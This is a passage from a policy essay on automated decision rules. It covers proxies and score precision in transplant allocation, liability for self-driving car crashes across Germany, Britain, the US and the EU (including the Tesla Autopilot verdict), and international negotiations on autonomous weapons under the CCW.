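A law can forbid software to use a trait, but the software may use a proxy, something that tends to go with the trait, and proxies are harder to find. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that an equation that adjusted for race put Black kidney patients at a disadvantage. Anyone who read that equation could see the adjustment. By contrast, a car that left less room for people who walk slowly, because they are less likely to step out suddenly, would treat old people worse without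 any information about age. A tester would not find this by swapping an old man for a young one who moves the same way, and would have to compare how much room the car gives old and young people in ordinary traffic.

A proxy can also be deliberate and fair. The lung score includes points for height because fewer donors' lungs fit short patients, and these points help women, who are shorter on average. The survival rating is more controversial. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, told OPTN that it puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage, even though a transplant helps them a great deal. But age also counts in their favour, because the urgency model raises the estimated risk of death on the waiting list by about a third for each extra ten years. Judging whether older patients lose overall requires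 looking at results, not just at one weight.

The numbers can also look more exact than they are. The weights in the lung score have four decimal places and add up to 99.9999, and the urgency model multiplies a patient's age by a number with sixteen decimal places. Tom scored 1.14 points higher than Maria. If the model underestimated Maria's survival over the next five years by three months, she should have been ahead. Probably no model can predict one person's survival that closely.

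OPTN could treat patients with very close scores as tied and choose between them by time on the list or by lot, as many people did in the kidney experiments when they could flip a coin. This would better reflect the limits of what the models can predict, but it isn't simple to apply. With a margin of two points, a patient on 36 would tie with patients on 34.5 and 37.5, but those two wouldn't tie with each other, so OPTN would also need a rule for ordering the three.

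## Who pays when the machine causes harm

Some autonomous cars will hit people whatever weights their engineers choose, and somebody will have to pay for the medical bills, lost wages and funerals. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Bergmann, 2026), a set of slides for a talk, lists three aims of liability: compensating victims, putting the cost on whoever controls, causes or benefits from the risk, and giving makers a reason to build safer products. These aims can conflict. For example, a scheme that pays every victim within a month may cost the maker so little that it has no reason to make its software safer.

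### Fault, strict liability and defect

Under a fault rule, the victim has to show that someone took less care than they should have. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a person is careless if she skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it guards against multiplied by the probability of that harm. The test works well enough for a driver who was looking at his phone. But when a car drives itself, the victim has to find a careless decision in the work of several hundred engineers.

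Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. The usual justification is that people who run something dangerous for their own benefit should pay for the harm it causes, even if they run it carefully.

Product liability is a mixture of the two. A manufacturing defect, such as a cracked brake hose, is a departure from the intended design, and the maker has to pay for the harm it causes however careful the factory was. A design defect is in the design itself, so every car of that model has it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends Tesla, describes two tests that Florida's courts use for design defects. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable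 alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving out that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under both tests, a court judges a 2019 car by what engineers knew in 2019.

Lawyers call this strict liability, but the second test is close to Hand's negligence test, so the victim still has to argue about what a reasonable engineer would have done. That is expensive when the design is millions of lines of code.

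### One crash in three countries

Suppose a car is driving itself through a town at dusk while its owner sits behind the wheel reading a book, as local law allows. The software fails to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car brakes too late. She breaks her pelvis and can't work for a year, which costs her 200,000 in the local currency. She wasn't looking, so a court would hold her 20% responsible and reduce her compensation to 160,000.

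In Germany she would claim first against the car's keeper. *Autonomously driving cars and the law in Germany* (Magnus, 2019) defines the keeper as the person who generally uses the car in their own interest and decides who drives it and when. She has to show that the car's operation injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The keeper avoids liability only in cases of force majeure, such as a sudden bolt of lightning. A malfunction in the driving system never qualifies, and courts rarely accept the defence. They rejected it even when a storm blew a parked trailer into another car, because the media had warned of the storm the day before.

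The keeper's compulsory insurance would therefore pay her €160,000. For automated driving, strict liability is capped at €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage, double the ordinary limits, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. Anyone with larger losses has to prove fault or a defect to recover the rest. The man with the book may also be liable, because German law presumes that a driver was at fault unless he shows otherwise. The law allows him to look away from the road while the system drives, but Magnus thinks a court might still blame him if paying attention would have prevented the crash.

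In Britain her claim would be against the car's insurer, under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. The insurer must pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and it can't use the policy's terms to avoid paying her. If the owner had ignored a software update that he knew was critical to safety, the insurer would still have to pay her, but it could recover the money from him if the policy allowed.

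The insurer may then claim from anyone else who would have been liable to her, including the maker. It has to prove the fault or defect that she did not have to prove, but it is much better placed to do so because it may have hundreds of similar claims and can afford experts. However, it needs the car's data to show whether the software or a person was in control, and Mondaq lists access to that data among the questions the government has yet to settle.

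Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in the driving seat of an authorised vehicle that is driving itself doesn't commit an offence because of how it drives. They lose this protection if the car signals them to take over and they let the time allowed run out, or if they have tampered with the equipment to make the system work where it shouldn't. If they take over moments before a crash that the car has made unavoidable, they remain protected as long as they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would. These sections apply to criminal offences, not to claims for damages, and were not yet in force when Parliament passed the Act.

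The British scheme has a gap for self-driving cars that still carry a safety driver. In September 2026 Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying passengers in such cars in London. The law firm Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) points out that the 2018 Act applies only when nobody needs to monitor the vehicle. If the safety driver has to monitor it, the insurer's automatic duty to pay probably doesn't apply, and the injured woman would have to prove that somebody was negligent.

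In most American states she would have to prove negligence or a defect from the start. The owner was not careless to read, so she would mainly have to pursue the maker. She would need experts to examine the software and might wait years for a jury. The experts could easily cost more than the $160,000 she is claiming, and then no lawyer would take her case unless the maker seemed likely to settle. If the crash had paralysed her, a jury might award her tens of millions. The American system can therefore pay a badly injured person far more than she would get in Germany, while leaving many people with moderate injuries worse off.

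### The verdict against Tesla

The best-known American verdict concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which, as sold in 2019, was a Level 2 system on the scale that engineers use. It could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road and stay ready to act, so the car was not driving itself in the British sense. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts and the points the two sides contested.

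On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't warn him or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was badly hurt.

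McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking and that watching the road was his job. But in the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. After a lockout, he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch Autopilot on again. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autopilot's steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let them use it on this road.

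The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla blamed the driver. The judge let the main design claims go to a jury, and Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

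In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total was $243 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

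Even if Tesla loses its appeal, it may pay less than the $243 million verdict. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times compensation, but they disagree about which compensation counts (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla counts only its own share, so it would owe 3 × $43 million plus $43 million, or $172 million. The plaintiffs count the whole $129 million, which would put the jury's $200 million punitive award well below the limit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot misled McGee (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). As of 9 November 2026,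 the court had not ruled, and Tesla was again blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict an "innovation tax". It argues that the plaintiffs never claimed a car without any driver assistance would have been defective, so Tesla could have limited its liability by leaving out technology that saves lives. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that lawyers who represent injured people told the same court that liability encourages safer products. Both groups have money at stake. The Chamber's argument is strongest for off-lane braking, which could make cars brake for obstacles that aren't there. It is weaker for the block on unsuitable roads, because the software already applied a lower speed limit off the highway and so could evidently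 distinguish between types of road. However, the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that a block wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car.

The verdict suggests that a maker can't count on a careless driver to take all the blame, and a fully automated car has no driver to share it with. The jury wasn't asked whom a car should hit.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

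The European Union has made it easier to prove a case against a maker. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs in the car or on a remote server, except for free and open-source software developed outside any business. A maker that controls a car's updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the car left the factory.

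The rules on evidence may matter more. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned. When the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect was likely. The maker can rebut each presumption. In the German version of the crash, the keeper's insurer has already paid the woman, but it could use the same rules to recover the money from the maker.

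Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive doesn't bind private companies by itself, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline would mostly have to rely on that country's existing law. Cars already on the market remain under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for years.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, to help people who claim that someone was at fault in providing or using an AI system. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters little to most cyclists, who can rely on keepers' insurance and the new product rules. It matters more to people such as a patient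 who thinks a hospital misused a ranking formula, because they will have to prove fault under national law without the directive's help.

### What the maker will calculate

The American legal scholar Bryan Casey argued in *Amoral Machines* (2017) that profit-maximising carmakers will program their cars to minimise expected legal liability, rather than choose crash rules by consulting moral theory. He compared these companies to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who wants to know only what the courts will do to him. If Casey is right, the people who decide how much a company must pay for a death have more influence over how its cars behave than any ethics commission.

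Suppose a carmaker could prevent five deaths over the lifetimes of a million cars by making a $40 change to each one. The change would cost $40 million, or $8 million for each death prevented. It would save the carmaker money if each death would otherwise have cost it more than $8 million in court.

| What the maker pays for each death | Saved by preventing five deaths | Does the change pay? |
|---|---|---|
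| $13 million | $65 million | Yes |
| 33% of $13 million, because a driver was mostly to blame | $21 million | No |
| $3 million | $15 million | No |

The first figure is roughly what the US Department of Transportation uses to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Courts, however, usually base much of the award for a death on the income and support that the family has lost, so the award for a retired victim might be nearer $3 million. If the change would save five people who are all retired, a company that bases its decision on expected liability will not make the change.

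Liability therefore puts different values on different lives, and few people would endorse those values if asked. A maker whose setting saved one well-paid parent and killed two pensioners would avoid $13 million in damages and pay $6 million. A maker with no moral view could reproduce Moral Machine respondents' preferences for the young and for people of high status just by tuning its cars to past awards. Damages for an injury can even exceed those for a death. In the Tesla case, the company's share of compensation was $23.1 million for Angulo, who survived, and $19.5 million for the estate of the woman who died.

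Germany's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics is only a partial answer, because the $40 decision happens in an office years before any crash.

Casey's prediction leaves out some of what a company fears. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after a fire in a Pinto car, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the smaller award and condemned Ford for weighing lives against profits when the repairs would have cost at most about $15 a car. A maker that wrote down the calculation above would create evidence for the next jury. Casey could reply that punitive damages are just another expected cost, but that cost rises when people find out how the company reasoned.

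Punitive damages can also make up for harm that a maker escapes paying for. If a maker pays for only one in five of the deaths it is responsible for, awards have to be five times as large to give it the right incentive. The total award against Tesla was 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be about right if Tesla normally escaped paying for more than four fifths of the harm. The jury did not make this calculation, and nobody knows the real fraction.

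Carmakers don't publish their reasons, so direct evidence that they reason as Casey predicts is hard to find. Ford and Gerdes began with the law, which fits the theory, but they drew on the duty of care itself rather than the cost of breaching it. Engineers also have consciences, and companies fear regulators and bad publicity. Expected liability is probably best seen as one strong pressure on the maker among several, and it is strongest where nobody outside the company can see the choice.

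### When the rule saves lives but hits someone

If a self-driving car swerves to avoid five people and kills a woman who would otherwise have been safe, her family can sue even if the rule the car followed saves lives overall. In Germany and Britain, the family would normally receive compensation without anyone having to decide whether the rule was right. In the United States, the maker would argue that no alternative design was safer, while the family's lawyer would show the jury that engineers had foreseen a death like hers and written the code anyway.

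The law has long accepted that someone can act justifiably and still owe compensation. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves drove the ship into the dock. The Minnesota court thought the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay for the damage because he had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. The same reasoning supports paying the woman's family, even though she can't be replaced as a dock can, but it doesn't show that the car was entitled to turn.

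Which deaths a manufacturer has to pay for can determine which rule it chooses. Suppose two people die each year if its cars swerve to protect the larger group, and ten die if the cars brake in their lanes. Suppose also that each death the manufacturer has to pay for costs it $13 million.

| | Brake in lane: ten deaths | Swerve: two deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Maker pays only if its car leaves the lane to hit someone | $0 | $26 million |
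| Maker pays for every death | $130 million | $26 million |

A company that follows Casey's prediction will brake and let ten people die under the first system, but swerve under the second. A legislature that holds makers strictly liable for every death therefore gives them a financial reason to sacrifice some people to save more, even if it writes nothing about that choice into the statute. The German ethics commission rejected such trade-offs. Letting juries decide which deaths were the maker's fault will probably encourage braking. Germany's keeper rule has a milder effect, because the cost reaches the maker only through insurance premiums and claims for defects.

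### Whether compliance should protect the maker

A maker might argue that a jury should not find its car's design defective if a regulator approved it. This defence has some merit, because a regulator can consider everyone a rule affects, including the people it saves, who never appear in court. A jury sees one victim at a time and already knows the outcome. One jury could find a car defective because it swerved and another could find the same model defective because it didn't, and no single rule in the software could satisfy both.

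Most laws don't treat compliance with safety rules as a full defence. Under American federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability, although the Supreme Court has blocked some claims that conflicted with a federal standard. Under the new EU directive, compliance excuses a manufacturer only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

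This caution is reasonable because regulators depend on makers for much of their information, and their standards go out of date quickly. The British draft standard is also too general to support a complete defence. A car could satisfy a minister that it drives like a careful and competent person and still leave cyclists slightly too little room. If compliance barred every claim, the maker would have no financial reason to correct this.

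The Chamber of Commerce argues more narrowly that a maker whose product meets all applicable industry standards shouldn't have to pay punitive damages. It relies on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court rejected a claim for punitive damages over Autopilot, partly because the system complied with industry and regulatory standards and Tesla had warned drivers against misusing it. This argument is more persuasive, because Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct close to reckless disregard for life. But an industry largely writes its own standards, so if every maker leaves out a cheap safety feature, they all still comply.

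A sensible compromise would protect the maker from punitive damages for a design choice if the regulator had examined that choice and the maker had disclosed everything it knew. Victims would still receive compensation. The protection would also give makers a reason to show regulators the weights they now keep to themselves.

### Compensation without a lawsuit

Another option is to compensate victims without a lawsuit. Since 1974 New Zealand has paid people for accidental injuries regardless of who was at fault, and in return they mostly can't sue for compensation. The United States has a narrower scheme for people injured by vaccines, funded by a tax on each dose. A fund for automated vehicles would collect a levy from makers or operators and pay anyone injured by such a vehicle.

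A fund would help the woman with the broken pelvis most in America, where her claim is too small to be worth suing over. She would not need to find a defect in software that its own engineers may struggle to explain. The fund could also pay the family of someone hit by a car that was following a justified rule, without anyone having to call the rule a defect. Makers could predict their costs, which would address much of the Chamber's complaint.

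However, a fund can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose makers pay a flat levy on each car sold, and the maker considering the $40 change has a tenth of the market. The change would save the fund $65 million, but the maker's share of that saving is only $6.5 million, so it won't spend the $40 million. Lawsuits also uncover facts. McGee's 23 lockouts became public because two people sued, and a fund that paid them promptly might never have asked for the records.

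Payments from a fund can also be low. In 1986, Congress limited the vaccine scheme's payment for a death to $250,000, far less than an American jury might award. A fund only for automated vehicles would treat people hit by a robotaxi better than people hit by an uninsured drunk driver. New Zealand avoids that unfairness by covering nearly all accidents, but few countries seem likely to copy it just for driverless cars.

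Some of these problems have remedies. The law could require investigators to publish their findings after every serious crash, and could base each maker's levy on the harm its cars cause. A legislature could also separate what a maker pays from what a family receives. If every death cost the maker $13 million, the $40 change would save it money even if all five victims were retired, and the fund could still compensate each family according to what it had lost. Makers would object to paying more than the families receive, but the price of a death would be the same for everyone, and a legislature would have to set it in public.

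## Seeking agreement between states on autonomous weapons

A legislature can put a price on road deaths because every carmaker that sells in its country has to obey it, but it has no such power over foreign armies. Governments that want limits on autonomous weapons have to negotiate with the governments building them, and any one state can block an agreement in the forum where they have mostly tried.

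States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The detailed rules are in protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state decides which protocols to join. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons in 2016.

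The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and no protocol covers autonomous weapons yet, so a state that opposes new limits can block them by continuing to object.

Consensus has sometimes produced strong rules. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army depended on them, and the main military powers eventually joined. But armies could do without blinding lasers fairly easily, whereas many now regard autonomous drones as essential.

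### What the experts agreed

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to write the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. He presented it to the other parties a week later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

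The group first had to describe the weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, just before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch put on record that the group understood the final description to depend on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected tests based on a system's purpose or primary function. A drone that can attack on its own therefore counts even if its maker sells it mainly for remote control.

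He also explained which human choices keep a weapon from counting as autonomous. If officers pick out a particular column of tanks and send a missile at it, they have chosen the targets, so the missile seems to fall outside the description. If they send a drone to attack any tanks it finds in a valley, the drone chooses among them and counts as autonomous, even though people told it what a tank looks like.

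Most of the prohibitions in the drafts restate international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. The most important prohibition applies when users can't anticipate and limit an autonomous weapon's effects in an attack as the law requires.

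Whether this prohibition covers a weapon depends on where an army uses it as well as on how accurate it is. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. On a test range with 50 of each, it would attack 47.5 tanks and 0.5 civilian vehicles on average, so about 1% of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles. In a district with 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, the same software would attack an average of 9.5 tanks and 9.9 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles. A commander who knows only the test result can't anticipate what the drone will do in the district.

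### What human control means

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations spent much of their last week changing this phrase, and the adopted version refers to "control and human judgment". Israel said in the debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that the old phrase could suggest a person supervising the weapon throughout its operation. It argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan a mission and decide to activate it.

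Singapore gave the example of an air-defence system that has seconds to stop an incoming missile. A person could hardly intervene usefully in that time, so a duty to keep control throughout would rule the system out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It requires people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, which they can do by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration, and by being able to switch the weapon off.

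This account of control is sensible, but it is only as strict as the limits. A commander who activates a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea has much more control over its effects than one who activates it for a week over a city. The ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make the safeguards optional.

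The group also removed a paragraph that told states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons they couldn't use lawfully. In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, that some would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. So he deleted the paragraph and left the matter for later. The December draft would also have stopped a weapon from significantly changing its own mission limits without human intervention. After the report was adopted, France listed this among the issues still missing from it.

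The ICRC called for two further limits in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and because police forces or criminals could acquire weapons built for armies. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because their status doesn't change with how they are being used. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

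States interpret even the agreed text differently. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Austria called for negotiations on a binding protocol based on the same text.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

On 29 October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China. An expert quoted in the article called China's position calculated ambiguity, since China favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

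The total was almost the same as in 2023, when the committee approved its first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* shows that the earlier text only asked for states' views and a report. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. By 2026 a similar number of states would vote for negotiations, although the United States had come to oppose them.

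Every UN member has a vote in that committee, but its resolutions don't oblige anyone to negotiate. The parties to the weapons convention could have started negotiations at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed talks on binding rules. According to Khaama Press, around 100 countries came to support such rules fairly quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

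The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. Anews reports that the group will recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement but acknowledged that it fell short of what the secretary-general wanted. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it watered down, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

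Treaty supporters did better on the timetable than on the content. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners had wanted a treaty within one year. The mandate allows two years and leaves the legal form undecided, which is a real concession by Washington. But its focus on applying humanitarian law is close to the US request in September for more work on how existing rules apply. The ICRC regards its proposed ban on targeting people as an addition to existing law, so an opponent could argue that the ban falls outside the group's main task, although the phrase "other possible measures" leaves some room for it.

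Deciding by consensus also allowed unrelated disputes to interfere. Excélsior reported beforehand that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. Procedural disagreements then prevented the parties from formally reviewing the convention, the usual purpose of such a conference.

### Whether existing law is enough

In 2025 the United States wanted the expert group to spell out the existing legal limits on autonomous weapons and the measures that would help armies follow them. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it told the group that "human judgment and control" was a new term, that humanitarian law didn't require it and that states interpreted it differently. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

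This position has some merit. A duty that every army defines for itself doesn't restrain anyone much, and a government that ignores the existing ban on attacking civilians would probably ignore a new treaty too. Clear guidance on testing weapons or choosing where they operate might prevent more deaths than an ambitious phrase about control.

Existing law relies on people to judge particular attacks, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Suppose a commander sends one to find rocket launchers in a town over the next twelve hours. To judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive, she has to consider both an attack beside a crowded market at noon and one beside the same market when it is empty at midnight. Humanitarian law requires her to make that judgement, but doesn't specify how many hours or streets one judgement can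 cover. A treaty could at least require her to set the area and hours beforehand and to abandon the mission if she couldn't predict the likely harm.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin defends autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger or a wish to avenge their friends, and under stress they may see what they expect to see. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any attack that broke them.

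If such machines killed fewer civilians, a total ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and its supporters should admit that. But Arkin's argument depends on armies demonstrating that performance, and he has supported a moratorium until they do. His governor could follow the rule against shooting people who surrender only if its sensors recognised surrender. His point about self-protection is also partly an argument against full autonomy, since a robot that does not need to protect itself can often wait for a person to look at the target. Armies reply that an enemy can jam the connection to that person, which is a large part of why they want autonomy.

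Human Rights Watch and its allies argue in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that autonomous weapons would erode accountability for unlawful killings. Under the December draft, responsibility can't pass to a machine, and states must keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command. That would identify someone to investigate, but not necessarily someone who is guilty. A war crime usually requires intent or something close to recklessness, and a commander who used a well-tested weapon within its limits might have neither, even if it destroyed a school. A pilot acting on bad intelligence can also make such a mistake without committing a war crime, so autonomy would widen an existing gap in accountability. The family of a child killed in the school would also have no equivalent of the German keeper's insurance to claim from.

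The argument from dignity applies even if autonomous weapons make no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a soldier whom a machine selects and kills is wronged even if the attack was lawful, because no human considered whether to spare him.

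One objection is that a gunner who shells a trench twenty miles away doesn't consider the men in it one by one either. A defender of Heyns can answer that the gunner has at least decided to attack those men, in that place, at that moment. This answer is persuasive for a weapon that searches for people over several days, but much less so for one that a commander activates over a single trench for two minutes. The dignity argument also gives little reason to ban a weapon that attacks only unmanned radar stations, so it supports the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

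### Consensus or a treaty of the willing

States that want a treaty don't have to wait for the expert group. They have four possible routes.

| Route | How it starts | Who can stop the result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group | The parties have agreed on its mandate | Any party to the convention |
| Conference under Article 8 of the convention | A majority of the parties, at least 65, agree | Probably any state taking part |
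| General Assembly | The Assembly votes to begin | A state that can persuade enough others to vote against |
| Separate treaty | A group of willing states meets | Only the states taking part |

In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026), Stop Killer Robots recommended the Article 8 route if consensus failed. It counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, just above the majority needed, but some of them may not want to defy the great powers. Article 8 also requires a conference called this way to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus. A majority might therefore be able to open negotiations but not finish them.

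States have used the General Assembly to get around a blocked consensus before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. A few days later its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. Years of work on a consensus text can still be useful if states later adopt it by a vote.

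The best-known treaty made among willing states bans anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the parties to the weapons convention could agree only on modest restrictions, so Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the United States hardly used such mines for decades afterwards, which suggests that a treaty can influence governments that refuse to join. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" closely follows that treaty's definition of a mine.

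Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the mine treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia didn't join would put its neighbours in the same position from the start. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol at the conference, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). But a protocol under the convention would have needed Russia's agreement, so Ukraine's support doesn't show that it would accept limits Russia had refused.

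Autonomous weapons are harder to inspect than mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but she can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval, and an army could change the software overnight. The expert group's capability test avoids arguments about a maker's intent, but it could cover a great many drones. A treaty could require armies to record each activation and attack, though they would be reluctant to show those records to a rival.

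South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but, like treaty opponents, worried about moving to another forum, warning that splitting the talks could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also wanted to avoid competing sets of rules. These concerns are a good reason to give the expert group its two years, but a weaker reason to keep the talks there indefinitely, because a consensus text that only restates existing law would change little for the states that sign it, however many do. A strong treaty without the main military powers would change more for its members, but it would leave out several of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

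States could use both approaches, one for each ban. A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects is more likely to win consensus, since Russia and the United States have already joined a report whose drafts contained one. A ban on targeting people goes further than either country is likely to accept, but willing states could adopt it in a separate treaty without leaving the convention. A country that accepted both bans might still have to fight an enemy bound only by the first, so its government would need to decide before signing whether it could defend its people without the weapons it was giving up.

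## Revising the rules

The experts working on autonomous weapons have until 2028 to recommend a legal form for their text, and the weapons will have changed by then. People who write rules for cars and waiting lists also have to write them before they can see much of what the rules do. They may want to revise a rule later for several reasons, each of which needs different evidence: the machine can do more, the human benchmark has moved, the rule has had an unintended effect, or people have changed their minds.

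### Four reasons to reopen a rule

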